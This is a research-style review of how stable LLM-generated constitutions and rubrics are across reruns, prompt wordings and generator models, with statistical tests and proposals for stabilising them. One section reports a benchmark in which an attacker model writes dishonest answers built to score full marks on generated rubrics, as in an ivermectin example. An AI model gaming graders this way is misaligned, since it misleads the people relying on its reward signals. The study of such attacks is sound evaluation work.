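To check that a rewording keeps the original meaning, the experimenter can list everything the original prompt requires, including the number of rules, their length, the opening words and the output format, and confirm that the new version requires all of it and nothing more. It is easy to add something by accident. *AlienBench* (2026) tests how original models are when they invent alien creatures, and one of the five hand-written paraphrases of its prompt adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which could steer a model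 towards more familiar biology.

People who don't know the purpose of the study should then look for a reply that would satisfy one version but not the other. This is a stricter test than asking how similar the prompts are. Embedding similarity can't replace it, because in the study by Subasic and colleagues it averaged 0.93 and had almost no relation to how well the judgements agreed. The experimenter could include the Chatbot Arena prompt as a decoy to test whether the checkers notice a real change.

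After the runs, the experimenter scores the similarity of every pair of constitutions, by matched principles or by decisions on held-out cases, and calculates

$$\Delta=\bar S_{\text{same wording}}-\bar S_{\text{different wording}}$$

Among 33 runs, 33 pairs share a wording and 495 don't. The wording has made little difference if similarity averages 0.60 within wordings and 0.58 between them, but a large one if the second average is 0.35. Because the pairs aren't independent, the experimenter should use a permutation test, which shuffles the wording labels among the runs thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled Δ is at least as large as the real one.

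*CriticGen* (2026) uses a similar control to test whether rubrics change when the answer changes. Two rubrics generated independently from the same question differed by only 0.09 in the words naming their criteria, so a larger difference between rubrics for different answers is more than rerun noise.

The overall Δ can hide a problem with a single wording. *Say It Another Way* (2025), a study of different types of paraphrase, found that averaging often hides the effect of a particular type. An evaluation therefore needs to measure each wording's average similarity to the others separately.

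The test works only on data where reruns agree reasonably well. The average overlap between reruns was 0.16 for PRISM's Group B, so even a paraphrase that replaced every principle could lower it by only 0.16. Group A's overlap was 0.78, which could fall much further and so make an effect easier to see.

A few runs with a changed instruction, such as the request for specific rules, would also help put Δ on a scale. Kan and colleagues' comparison of image-generation rubrics has such a scale, including a middle step. Rubrics for other instructions of the same type had an average similarity of 0.597, only slightly above the figure for different types. If the changed instruction leaves the constitutions as similar as plain reruns do, either the measure is too coarse to detect a difference or the pipeline isn't responding to its prompt.

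## Changing the generator model

Two models can generate different principles from the same preference pair and instructions. Published comparisons show large differences between models' constitutions, but most replaced every model in the pipeline at once, not just the generator. Few ran each model enough times to distinguish consistent differences between models from random variation between runs.

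### Why models propose different principles

Suppose a user asks how to cook rice. The preferred answer gives exact quantities, numbers its steps and ends with encouragement, while the rejected answer is one vague paragraph. One model might generate the principle "gives exact measurements", another "is easy to follow" and a third "encourages the user". All three principles fit the pair, so the choice between them depends on the model.

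Generator models may differ because of their training. Developers train their models on different text, and then on different feedback about what makes an answer good. A model whose feedback rewarded warmth may pick out the encouragement first. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, suggest that training gives each model its own "evaluation dialect", a consistent standard of quality that other models only partly share. They inferred this from the models' outputs and did not vary the training.

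Models may also generalise to different degrees. From the rice pair, one could propose "states the ratio of water to rice" and another "is specific". Clifford and colleagues report how many pairs each selected principle applied to, and the results for DeepSeek v3.1 Chat suggest that this is not a fixed habit. Its median principle applied to only about two training pairs on AlpacaEval, but to 21.5% of those on Chatbot Arena, the highest figure among six models. (DeepSeek is the safest model to follow here, because one of the paper's tables seems to list several other models' figures against the wrong names.)

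A third possible cause is that models start with different priors about what matters. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, but there was little consensus between models even on those. The choice of model affected the outcomes more than the prompt's wording did.

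Those models were stating their own preferences, whereas a generator has to explain someone else's. Still, the prompt that Clifford and colleagues used asks for only the most critical factors behind each choice, and a model will probably name the factors it usually treats as critical. ICAI's vote should remove factors that don't fit the data, but where the patterns in the data are weak, the generator's tendencies will influence the final list more.

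### Two constitutions with the same accuracy

The most direct comparison of models in ICAI is an example in an appendix. Clifford and colleagues ran the pipeline on PRISM with six models and printed the first ten of 30 principles for two of them, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini. With a language model as the judge, DeepSeek's constitution reproduced 65.7% of 400 held-out choices and GPT-4o-mini's 66.0%, a difference of one choice.

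DeepSeek's principles include "expresses understanding of the user's concern", "focuses on interpersonal relationships context" and "fully embodies the character's traits". GPT-4o-mini's include "invites further elaboration on topics", "includes practical cashflow management advice" and "suggests regular maintenance for longevity". Under the same lenient hand-matching used for the PRISM group lists, the two sets of ten share one principle, a preference for detail (about meals in one list and cleaning in the other). This gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.05, although the other 20 principles in each constitution could contain more matches.

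Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the accuracies were so close. That choice suits their argument that accuracy does not single out one constitution, but it doesn't show how much two models usually differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-nano tied at 69.3% on the same test, and the paper doesn't print their PRISM constitutions.

The example also can't show that the choice of model caused the difference, because each model ran only once. Reruns of a single model on PRISM's Group B overlapped by 0.16 on average, so two lists with almost nothing in common are not surprising on similar data.

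The two models may have received different training pairs. A run used about 100 calls to generate candidates, so if each call contained one pair, as the prompt implies, the generator received about 100 of the 800 pairs. Clifford and colleagues don't report whether both models received the same ones. Two independent samples of 100 would share only 12 or 13 pairs on average. Principles about cash flow, cleaning and meals seem to come from particular conversations, so part of the contrast between the models may be due to which conversations each happened to receive.

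The later voting and selection steps could have widened the gap. Each model voted on its own candidates, and models often vote differently on the same principle, so both could have proposed an idea that only one kept. Selection was greedy, so one different choice near the top of the list also changes the choices that follow.

The judge is probably much of the reason such different lists scored almost the same. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can fill gaps in a vague or narrow constitution with its own preferences, which a majority vote can't do. Under majority vote, the DeepSeek constitution scored 65.2% and the GPT-4o-mini one 60.8%. A gap of that size on 400 pairs could be due to chance, but the near-tie under the judge is only weak evidence that the two lists explain the data equally well.

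*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) comes closer to isolating the generator's effect, for rubrics written to judge a single query. It tested four models, each running all the agents that write the rubric, and always used GPT-4.1-mini as the final judge. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, ranged from 64% with GPT-4.1 as the generator to 86% with the best of the four. On two other tests, the range was only about six points and three points. So changing the generator can affect accuracy a great deal even when the judge stays the same, but how much depends on the task. Skalnes and colleagues found most of their comparisons between rubric generators inconclusive, and where there was a difference, large models did slightly better.

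A similar test of ICAI could run three generators six times each on the same 100 pairs, keeping the annotator and executor fixed. The Δ from the paraphrase test also works here, with the generator model replacing the wording as the variable.

### Rubrics from five models

Siro and colleagues compared the rubrics written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Each model received a task description and had to define criteria for judging answers, giving each criterion a name, a description and a scale. The four tasks were general assistance, news summaries, biomedical summaries and open-ended conversation. Prompts contained either the task description alone, the description with example inputs, or the description with inputs and one good and one bad answer. This gave 60 combinations of model, task and prompt type.

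Many of the criteria recurred. "Relevance" appeared 55 times across the 60 combinations, "coherence" 35 times and "accuracy" 30 times, and the seven most common names made up more than 60% of all criteria. About 40 other names appeared only once, although some were rewordings of each other.

The shared criteria are also the most general ones. For conversations, GPT-4o and Llama both listed coherence, engagement and relevance. GPT-4o added creativity, depth, humour and politeness, while Llama added fluency and contextual understanding. Three shared criteria out of nine give a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. For biomedical summaries, the overlap is 0.27 when criteria are matched by name, or 0.40 if GPT-4o's "coverage" is treated as equivalent to Llama's "completeness".

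Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has a consistent idea of quality, but that these ideas differ across models. Their evidence for consistency comes mostly from scoring. They had each model apply its own rubric with and without examples, and report that the two sets of scores typically agreed 70–90% of the time, but in their table agreement reached 70% in 11 of 20 cases and was as low as 41%. They don't report generating rubrics repeatedly from the same prompt, and they sampled at temperature 0.7, so the differences between GPT-4o's and Llama's lists include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation.

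The evidence for fragmentation comes from having other models apply the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama wrote. On biomedical summaries, the models hardly agreed on scores, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between raters, with a maximum of 1) below 0.2 for every criterion. But they did little better with human-written criteria for the same summaries, where the highest correlation was 0.31. The difficulty of judging biomedical text explains the low agreement at least as well as separate dialects do. On conversations, the models agreed more closely on Llama's criteria (0.73 to 0.81) than on the human ones (0.55 to 0.76), which is the opposite of what the dialect theory predicts. This comparison is rough because the scales differed.

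The study therefore suggests that these models generate a shared set of general criteria but differ in the specific ones they add.

### Six model families in a simulated assembly

Ricaud and Galushko provide the largest comparison of models writing constitutions. To find out whether AI can draft original law, they had models write a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. The models had no preference pairs, so the content had to come from the prompts, the characters' instructions, a few reference documents and the model itself. Differences between models should therefore be more visible here than in ICAI.

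The generator models were DeepSeek V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2, Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air and Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. In each session, a single model played every character: an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, a digital rights expert and a neutral secretary. Half of the sessions also had an authoritarian antagonist called the Hegemon.

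A session had five phases. First, each debater wrote three or four articles without seeing the others' work, and the secretary pooled them and removed the names. The debaters then reacted to the pooled articles, and the secretary summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Next, each debater read the summary and made a final argument. The secretary then compressed the summary and final arguments into a draft constitution of two to four articles, each with three to five points. Finally, the debaters voted on every point.

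The experiment used a two-by-two design that varied whether the Hegemon was present and whether humans could enter the agents' virtual world. Four of the models ran twice under each of the four conditions, and Elephant Alpha and the Z-AI model ran once under each. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses, which Claude models helped sort into 11 themes and 50 subcategories. Two human coders independently assigned themes to 100 of the clauses and agreed on 64% of them.

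Some provisions recurred in nearly every session. The table lists them alongside rarer ones and the instructions from the task prompt in the paper's appendix.

| Provision | Sessions out of 40 | What the task prompt requested |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on "digital slavery" | 40 | Red lines, with no examples |
| Any rule about ending an agent | 38 | Negative rights, with no examples |
| Consent before modification | 35 | Nothing on this |
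| Due process | About 35 | Nothing on this |
| Self-modification as a right | About 30 | Nothing on this |
| Who may end an agent | 14 | Nothing on this |
| Any provision about humans | 13 | Nothing, though the prompt mentions humans when it describes the world |
| Return to an earlier saved state | 11 | Nothing on this |

If a provision appears in all 40 of 40 independent sessions, the 95% interval for its true recurrence rate is 91% to 100%. The three constitutions printed per dataset for ICAI allow only a much less precise estimate.

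The figure depends on a broad definition of the ban. Ricaud and Galushko count 40 sessions by including clauses that mention digital slavery but have a different main subject, such as the integrity of an agent's existence. Each clause has one tag, and only 12 of the 627 are tagged for digital slavery, so the ban would appear in at most 12 sessions if counted by tag alone.

Agreement also falls as the provisions become more specific. Almost every constitution has a rule about ending an agent, but barely a third specify who may make that decision. Many of the clauses require due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to carry it out. A principle such as "no arbitrary termination" can appear in every run while the rule needed to decide an actual case changes between runs or never appears.

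### Whether the prompt suggested the shared core

The task prompt tells the model to write an "AI Bill of Rights" for an AI nation. It requires the bill to cover negative rights, positive rights, protections for vulnerable groups, obligations and red lines, but never mentions slavery.

That list directly accounts for part of the shared core. The prompt requires special protection for vulnerable agents, which is one of the five main topics across the sessions. For other provisions, the prompt gives only a heading. Negative rights are protections against interference, and bans on slavery and arbitrary killing are standard examples in human rights law. A guaranteed minimum of computing power, another main topic, is an easy choice for a positive right because it resembles social security. A model trained on many constitutions would probably fill in these headings the same way each time, and so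 would a different model trained on the same constitutions.

Due process and consent to modification have no heading of their own in the prompt, yet both appear in about 35 sessions. Their recurrence is better evidence that the models share ideas about what a constitution should contain. But the models also had other sources in common. The digital rights expert could consult the same four documents on digital rights in every session. The characters' instructions, which Ricaud and Galushko published separately from the paper, could also have suggested some of the core.

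The provisions about humans are a useful contrast because no heading required them. They appear in nine of the 20 sessions whose world was open to humans and four of the 20 whose world was closed, but chance could explain this difference (p ≈ 0.18 on Fisher's exact test). The model seems to matter more, since Gemini wrote 18 of the 33 clauses that mention humans, Mistral wrote nine, and the other four models together wrote six.

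A direct test would be to rerun the assembly with the same characters and a prompt that asks only for a constitution, without the list of required headings. If the ban on digital slavery still appeared in nearly every session, the list could not be the reason for it.

### What each family emphasised

Beyond the shared core, each model family had its own distribution of themes. Cognitive autonomy and expression made up 50% of the Z-AI model's clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS. Red lines and harm made up 20% of the clauses for DeepSeek and Gemini, and about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. Mistral wrote more about non-discrimination, control of data and due process. DeepSeek's main emphasis was the integrity of an agent's existence, but this is one of three themes whose boundaries were unclear to both the human coders and Claude, and also in the embeddings.

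Ricaud and Galushko call these signatures reproducible. They also mention large differences between runs, but don't report how much a theme's share varied among sessions with the same model, which is needed to judge the signatures.

Z-AI probably writes more about cognitive autonomy than GPT-OSS does, though perhaps not four times as much. At the average of about 16 clauses per session, Z-AI's 50% is a share of roughly 63 clauses and GPT-OSS's 12% a share of roughly 125. If the clauses were independent, the gap would be more than five standard errors. But the secretary grouped clauses into articles, and the clauses within an article tend to be about the same subject. If each article counts as one observation, the gap falls to between two and three standard errors. This is also the largest of many contrasts, so chance may have exaggerated it.

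The study can't show where a signature arises, because one model filled every role. Z-AI's debaters might propose more articles about autonomy, or its secretary might keep more of them. The final vote couldn't correct either tendency, because the 627 clauses come from the draft the debaters voted on, including any points they rejected.

### The effect of the debate settings

Adding the Hegemon had no detectable effect on the mix of themes. Ricaud and Galushko note that a single opponent can't defeat anything under majority rule. The Hegemon's votes also came too late to change the draft, so any influence had to come through its proposals and arguments. How much the Hegemon opposed the others depended on the model, even though the instructions to disagree were the same. In the Mistral and Elephant sessions, it voted for every provision and made cooperative proposals from the first phase, while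 in the Z-AI session it voted against 94% of provisions.

To measure what the debate contributed, Ricaud and Galushko had two outside models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, redraft the constitution for every session. Each wrote one version from the opening proposals alone and another from the debate that followed. With the debate, the share of clauses on non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, and the share on transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%. These shifts were larger than expected by chance but much smaller than the differences between families. Because the same two models redrafted for all six families, a breakdown by family could also help show whether the signatures were already present in the proposals, but the paper doesn't give one.

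The speaking order, which was set by accident, may have mattered more than the planned settings. The software loaded the characters alphabetically by file name, so the digital rights expert spoke first in all 40 sessions. This character supplied 36% of the clauses that could be traced to an opening proposal, while the other regular debaters supplied around 15% each. Ricaud and Galushko attribute the difference to speaking first. But the expert also had reference documents that the other regular debaters lacked, so the effects of the order and the documents are hard to separate. Shuffling the file names between sessions would have separated them without adding any sessions.

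## Whether different constitutions lead to different decisions

Two runs can produce quite different principles that may still lead to the same choices between answers. Different principles often favour the same answer, and a capable judge can fill in whatever a list leaves out. People use a constitution to make these choices, so if two lists lead to the same ones, the lists are interchangeable, and comparing their principles exaggerates how unstable the pipeline is.

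In the ICAI runs for User A of Chatbot Arena, the best and worst constitutions shared no principles, yet they led to different decisions on only one of the 12 pairs. The judge got 10 of the pairs right with no constitution, so it probably made most of these decisions from its own preferences, whichever constitution it received. A fair test of whether different constitutions lead to different decisions needs cases where the constitution affects the judge's choice, and it has to compare the decisions case by case.

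### Equal accuracy leaves room for disagreement

Researchers usually report only how many human choices each constitution reproduces, but two constitutions with the same score can decide many cases differently. Suppose each is right on 65 of 100 cases, and each case has two possible answers. If both fail on the same 35 cases, they agree on all 100. If the first fails on cases 1 to 35 and the second on cases 36 to 70, they disagree on those 70. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 46.

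More generally, if two constitutions have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ of at least 50%, the share of cases on which they disagree, $D$, has these limits:

$$|a_1-a_2|\ \le\ D\ \le\ (1-a_1)+(1-a_2)$$

Two constitutions that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases, but the possible range is wider when accuracy is lower. The two PRISM constitutions that Clifford and colleagues matched on accuracy had almost no principles in common, and they could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 273 of the 400 test cases. The comparison covered their content and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often they actually disagreed.

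The same paper also shows that methods with similar accuracy can make different decisions. Majority vote and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, both turned the annotator's votes on the same principles into final decisions. Their average test accuracies were 60.7% and 61.3%, but they agreed on only 80.4% of cases. Majority vote alone was right in about 10% of all cases, and LightGBM alone was right in about another 10%.

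Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting principles from the same candidates. Their greedy rule produced a more varied list, while ranking by correct minus incorrect votes produced several near-duplicates. A model judge's average accuracy was almost the same with both lists (64.5% and 64.1%), but the lists could still lead to different decisions on many cases.

### Five full runs with similar scores

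The best evidence that performance holds up when the whole pipeline is rerun comes from Auto-Rubric, a related pipeline that judges answers without training a model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. For each preference pair, a language model writes criteria, checks whether they lead to the preferred answer and revises them up to ten times. The pipeline then keeps criteria whose embeddings differ, and stops when new pairs add little. In the main experiment it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which it organised under five headings such as "Clarity & Structured Presentation". Xie and colleagues call the result a rubric, but they applied the same list to every question, so it works like a constitution.

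They ran the whole pipeline five times with different seeds and different samples of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation for one judge, Qwen3-32B. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the average accuracy with criteria.

| Benchmark | No criteria | Criteria from five runs | Most that two runs could disagree |
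|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.98% ± 0.08 | 93.75% ± 0.18 | about 13% |
| RewardBench2 | 75.62% ± 0.15 | 82.15% ± 0.35 | about 36% |
| RM-Bench | 85.71% ± 0.11 | 88.05% ± 0.22 | about 24% |
| JudgeBench | 75.68% ± 0.13 | 80.72% ± 0.31 | about 39% |

With a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, the standard deviations were similar, from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The criteria barely changed the RewardBench score, so it is unsurprising that the score was stable across runs. The RewardBench2 result is more impressive because the criteria raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and the gain was nearly the same in every run.

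Such a small spread is also weak evidence that the decisions were stable. If two runs lead to different decisions on *d* cases, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, their numbers of correct answers will typically differ by about √*d*. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, a standard deviation of 0.35 points would fit about 25 changed decisions between two runs. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the 95% interval for the number of changes extends from about 9 to 200. The number could be higher if the changes cancel systematically, for example if one list is better on mathematics and another on safety.

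Majority voting also helped steady the scores. The judge voted ten times on each RewardBench2 case and five times on each case from RewardBench and JudgeBench. The scores would probably vary more if the judge voted only once per case.

Xie and colleagues state that each run produced a different set of criteria, but they do not report how different the sets were or how often they led to the same verdict. They could have measured how often the verdicts agreed without any more model calls, since the judge had already applied all five sets to the same cases.

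Changing the source of the preferences had a larger effect than drawing a new sample. Qwen3-32B was less accurate with criteria from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, than with criteria from HelpSteer3, by 1.6 points on RewardBench2 and 1.7 points on JudgeBench. Both differences are around five times the standard deviation between runs.

### Writing a new rubric for the same task

Studies of task-specific rubrics come closer to measuring individual decisions. A general constitution might include a principle favoring the answer that "follows the requested format", whereas a rubric for one coding task can specify the function that needs to change. Each rubric covers only one task, so leaving out a criterion can have a large effect on that task and none on any other. These pipelines usually have no human preferences on the task to test criteria against, so they cannot use the vote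 that removes many bad principles in ICAI.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score patches (proposed changes to a program's code). One model reads the code before anyone has fixed the problem and writes roughly ten yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. Another model judges each patch against them, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

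In one of their cases, two of the nine criteria accounted for the whole difference in score between two patches. The task was to stop a date form in the web framework Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. One patch returned the entered numbers as text, while the project's official fix returned "0-0-0". The two criteria required returning the numbers as text, so that patch scored 1.0 and the official fix 0.773. If a rerun had left out those two criteria and kept the rest, both would have scored 1.0.

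To measure repeatability, Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks. The three sets were similar in size and weighting. They averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per task, and the share of weight given to each of four broad areas, such as runtime behaviour, differed by at most half a percentage point. The scores were much less stable, with a new rubric changing a patch's score by about 0.11 on average across 1,451 patches.

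The table separates the effect of a new rubric from the judge's own noise, using four patches per task.

| Measure | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Agreement on the order of patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.960 | 0.732–0.750 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

A new rubric therefore caused about four times as much variation as a repeated judgment. The figures for new rubrics contain little judge noise, because Gerek and colleagues averaged five judgments under each rubric before comparing rubrics. The last row understates the difference, because the 63 tasks had to keep the same order across all five judgments, while the 33 to 37 tasks had to keep it across only two rubrics.

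Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.74 means that about one pair of patches in eight swaps places, compared with one in 50 at 0.96. These patches were fairly easy to separate, because for each task the researchers took the official fix and the submissions with the lowest, median and highest original scores. Patches of similar quality would probably swap more often.

The image rubrics that Kan and colleagues generated look more stable, but the researchers compared only the rubrics' content. Five rubrics for the same image-editing instruction had an average similarity of 0.800, slightly higher than for image generation. The weights of matching dimensions differed by 0.10 to 0.11 on average. Kan and colleagues call this difference small, but it is about a third of the average weight (about 0.3) in a rubric with three or four dimensions.

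A difference of that size can reverse a close decision. Suppose image A scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for style, while image B scores 3 for both. With weights of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.45 for style, A wins 3.1 to 3.0. If the weights are swapped, B wins 3.0 to 2.9.

In Kan and colleagues' comparison of three model families, the generator receives the human preference along with the images and writes a rubric to explain it. Different rubrics that support the same decision therefore can't show that the models would have reached that decision independently.

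### When a new rubric changes the verdict

Qin and colleagues tested whether a rubric rewards a dishonest answer at least as much as an honest one, a decision that directly affects training. Each task in their benchmark, ImpossibleRubrics, has a few documents and a question worded to elicit a conclusion the documents don't support. A generator writes a rubric, and an attacker model writes an answer designed to score well on it. A judge then scores this answer and an honest one. A fourth model, the oracle, checks the attacker's answer against a written list of permitted and prohibited claims.

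One question asked for an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents don't support any figure, scored 36.

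With Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded with some of the six rubrics and failed with others on 27 of the 45 difficult tasks. Someone who generated only one rubric for one of those 27 tasks could therefore have reached either verdict by chance.

Differences between the rubrics probably don't explain all 27 tasks with mixed verdicts. When Qin and colleagues repeated the process with identical rubrics, the verdict changed on 3 of 22 tasks. If that much noise affected every task equally, six equivalent rubrics would give mixed verdicts on about 17 of the 45 tasks. The noise estimate is very rough because it comes from only 22 tasks, but 27 almost certainly overstates how often the rubric changed the verdict.

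The 45 tasks are also unusually hard, because Qin and colleagues chose tasks where attacks had succeeded against at least two of three earlier generators. On their main benchmark of 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against only 13% of Opus 4.8's rubrics, so mixed verdicts are probably less common there.

Two other models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, had fewer mixed tasks (7 and 12), but this doesn't show that they write more consistent rubrics. They had only three rubrics per task. If an attack succeeds against 20% of the rubrics a model might write for a task, three rubrics will give mixed verdicts 48% of the time and six will give them 74% of the time. Attacks also succeeded against over 80% of these two models' rubrics, which makes mixed verdicts less likely.

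### Disagreement with the principles held fixed

Clifford and colleagues provide part of the noise floor for decisions in ICAI. The table gives average agreement over their datasets and models.

| What changes | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one model annotates twice | Whether a principle applies | 87.0% |
| Nothing: one model annotates twice | Which answer it favours | 80.5% |
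| The annotator model | Whether a principle applies | 82.8% |
| The annotator model | Which answer it favours | 72.2% |
| The executor: majority vote replaces a model judge | The final decision | 73.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.0% instead of 72.2%, but in its tables the higher figure belongs to a refined set of principles.)

Agreement between different annotators varies widely depending on the models. The five pairs that include GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed on about 66% of votes, and the other ten pairs averaged 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9%, nearly as often as a model agrees with itself. The margins of error for single pairs are wide because each figure comes from three datasets, but changing the annotator evidently doesn't always add much disagreement.

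In the last row, which covers final decisions, the judge was right 64.5% of the time and majority vote 60.7%. Since the two agreed on 73.4% of cases, only the judge was right on about 15% and only majority vote on about 11%.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from cases where the principles give no guidance. When no principle applies or the votes are tied, majority vote defaults to answer A, whereas the judge can use its own preferences. This would help explain why agreement rose to 78.4% when Clifford and colleagues refined the principles to cover more cases.

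The table doesn't show how often a judge repeats its own final decision with the same constitution, which is the most important baseline here. The 80.5% figure can't substitute for it, because a judge making a final decision weighs all the principles at once instead of voting on each. An experimenter comparing two constitutions should therefore have the same judge apply each one twice. If the judge agrees with itself on 90% of cases under either constitution but on only 75% across the two, the change of constitution explains much of the disagreement.

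Qin and colleagues found that the choice of model applying the rules can matter a great deal. They gave three oracle models the same 45 attack answers and the same written requirements. Claude Opus 5 found violations in 15 answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 30 and GPT-5.6-sol in 34. Changing the judge had less effect. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models scored 60 pairs of honest and attack answers using the same rubrics, and the choice of judge changed whether the attack scored at least as high as the honest answer in only four pairs. Those rubrics spell out how to award points, which may leave less room for interpretation than a general principle does.

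### Stable averages and unstable cases

Across these studies, averages over many cases change much less than individual verdicts. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.6-sol, Qin and colleagues used three rubrics for each of 20 tasks. The number of tasks on which attacks succeeded barely changed (7, 7 and 6), but the verdict differed between rubrics on three tasks.

Gerek and colleagues found the same pattern. For each of 77 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, they calculated the chance that a patch that passed the project's tests would score higher than one that failed. The averages for the three sets of rubrics were 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. The results for individual tasks correlated at only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets, so one set's rubric could work well on a task where another set's rubric worked much worse.

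Close decisions are the most likely to change. Suppose five principles apply to a pair and each vote again has an 11% chance of differing from the annotator's usual one. If the usual votes are unanimous, the majority decision changes about 1% of the time. If they split three to two, it changes about 24% of the time. Replacing one principle with another can also change the result of a close vote. Gerek and colleagues' judge was similarly less consistent on patches with middling scores. Its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.034 for patches originally scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.012 for those at 0.8 or above.

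Averages may be less stable with a general constitution than with task-specific rubrics, because a constitution applies to every case. In Gerek and colleagues' study, each task had its own rubric, so a poor one affected only that task and had little effect on the average. If a run leaves a principle about honesty out of a constitution, the omission can affect every case where honesty matters, and testing the same constitution on more cases won't average out the effect. The five runs by Xie and colleagues are reassuring because each used one list throughout, but they cover only one pipeline and four benchmarks on which the judges already did well without any criteria.

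## Ways to make a generated constitution more stable

A pipeline's designer can try to remove the sources of variation, or accept that runs vary and combine many of them. Researchers have tried both, but they have mostly measured accuracy. No published study appears to show that either approach makes reruns produce more similar principles, so the arguments for each are based largely on how it works rather than on measured stability.

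### Reproducing the same text

Fixing the seed and setting the temperature to zero don't guarantee the same text on every run. Clifford and colleagues made all their model calls at temperature zero, yet self-agreement in votes was 80.5%.

Much of the remaining variation comes from how servers handle requests, according to September 2025 work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, summarised in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, so rounding can differ when the server is busier. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling. Removing the remaining variation requires batch-invariant software, which gives each request the same result whatever else is in the batch.

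*CoRun* (2026) reports a test of such software in which three models each answered 32 prompts, first one at a time and then in a single batch. The tokens and their probabilities matched exactly, though no answer was longer than eight tokens, which is shorter than most principles. The main drawback is lower speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server with 11 requests produced 56% fewer tokens per second when one of them had to be deterministic, because the whole batch then had to use the slower software.

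Determinism lets other people confirm that a published constitution came from the stated pipeline, but it doesn't make the pipeline stable. If the seed determines which of 20 equally likely constitutions appears, a new seed changes the result 95% of the time. Someone could try 20 seeds and publish the result they liked best, and that result would still reproduce. Announcing the seed in advance would prevent this.

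### Choosing candidates less randomly

Generating more candidates reduces the chance that an idea is missing by accident. If the generator model proposes an idea on 5% of calls, 40 calls miss it 13% of the time and 100 calls miss it 0.6% of the time. The extra candidates add little work as long as the number of clusters stays the same, because the annotator still votes on only one candidate per cluster.

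The random draw from each cluster is also easy to replace. Henneking and Beger instead take the candidate whose vector is closest to the cluster's centre. If eight of ten candidates are near-copies of "is polite" and two are odd, a random draw picks an odd one 20% of the time, while taking the most central candidate almost always gives a politeness principle. The result can still change between runs, because new candidates move the centres and may form different clusters. If a cluster mixes two ideas, the most central candidate may also be a bland one that expresses neither.

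Henneking and Beger didn't rerun their pipeline, and they changed the prompt when they introduced central choice, so the benefit of central choice is unmeasured. They also built a second version that finds shared patterns before it writes any principles. It uses three embedding models, for content, style and sentiment, to represent the difference between the two answers in each pair. It then clusters these differences and gives the generator three similar pairs at once. On synthetic data, at least two of the three pairs in each of the best five groups came from the same true principle. The resulting constitution scored 5.4 for similarity to the true one, compared with 5.0 for the original method and 5.8 for the true constitution compared with itself. The 0.4-point gain is encouraging, but without reruns it could be noise. The extra embedding makes the method slow on large datasets.

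Xie and colleagues select for variety instead. Their program adds criteria one at a time, choosing the one whose vector differs most usefully from those already on the list. This raised accuracy on RewardBench2 from 79.1% with random selection to 82.3%, a gain about nine times the standard deviation between their full runs. But the method may not make the content of the constitution more stable, because it tends to pick unusual candidates that the next run doesn't produce.

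### Keeping the principles that recur

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes a way to combine the results of an unstable selection procedure: run it on many random halves of the data and keep the variables that it selects in a large share of runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a cutoff between 60% and 90%, and about 100 half-samples. In one test, they took data on 4,088 bacterial genes and turned all but six into pure noise by scrambling them. A standard method tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the scrambled genes. When they looked at how often the method selected each gene, at least four of the six unscrambled genes stood out clearly, and all six did in a version that added more randomness.

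The same procedure for a constitution, with ten runs and a threshold of 70%, has six steps:

1. Draw ten random halves of the source material.
2. Run the whole pipeline on each half, with a fresh seed and the same settings.
3. Pool the principles, hide which run each came from, and sort them into themes.
4. Count the runs in which each theme appears. Two principles on one theme in the same run count once.
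5. Keep the themes that appear in at least seven runs.
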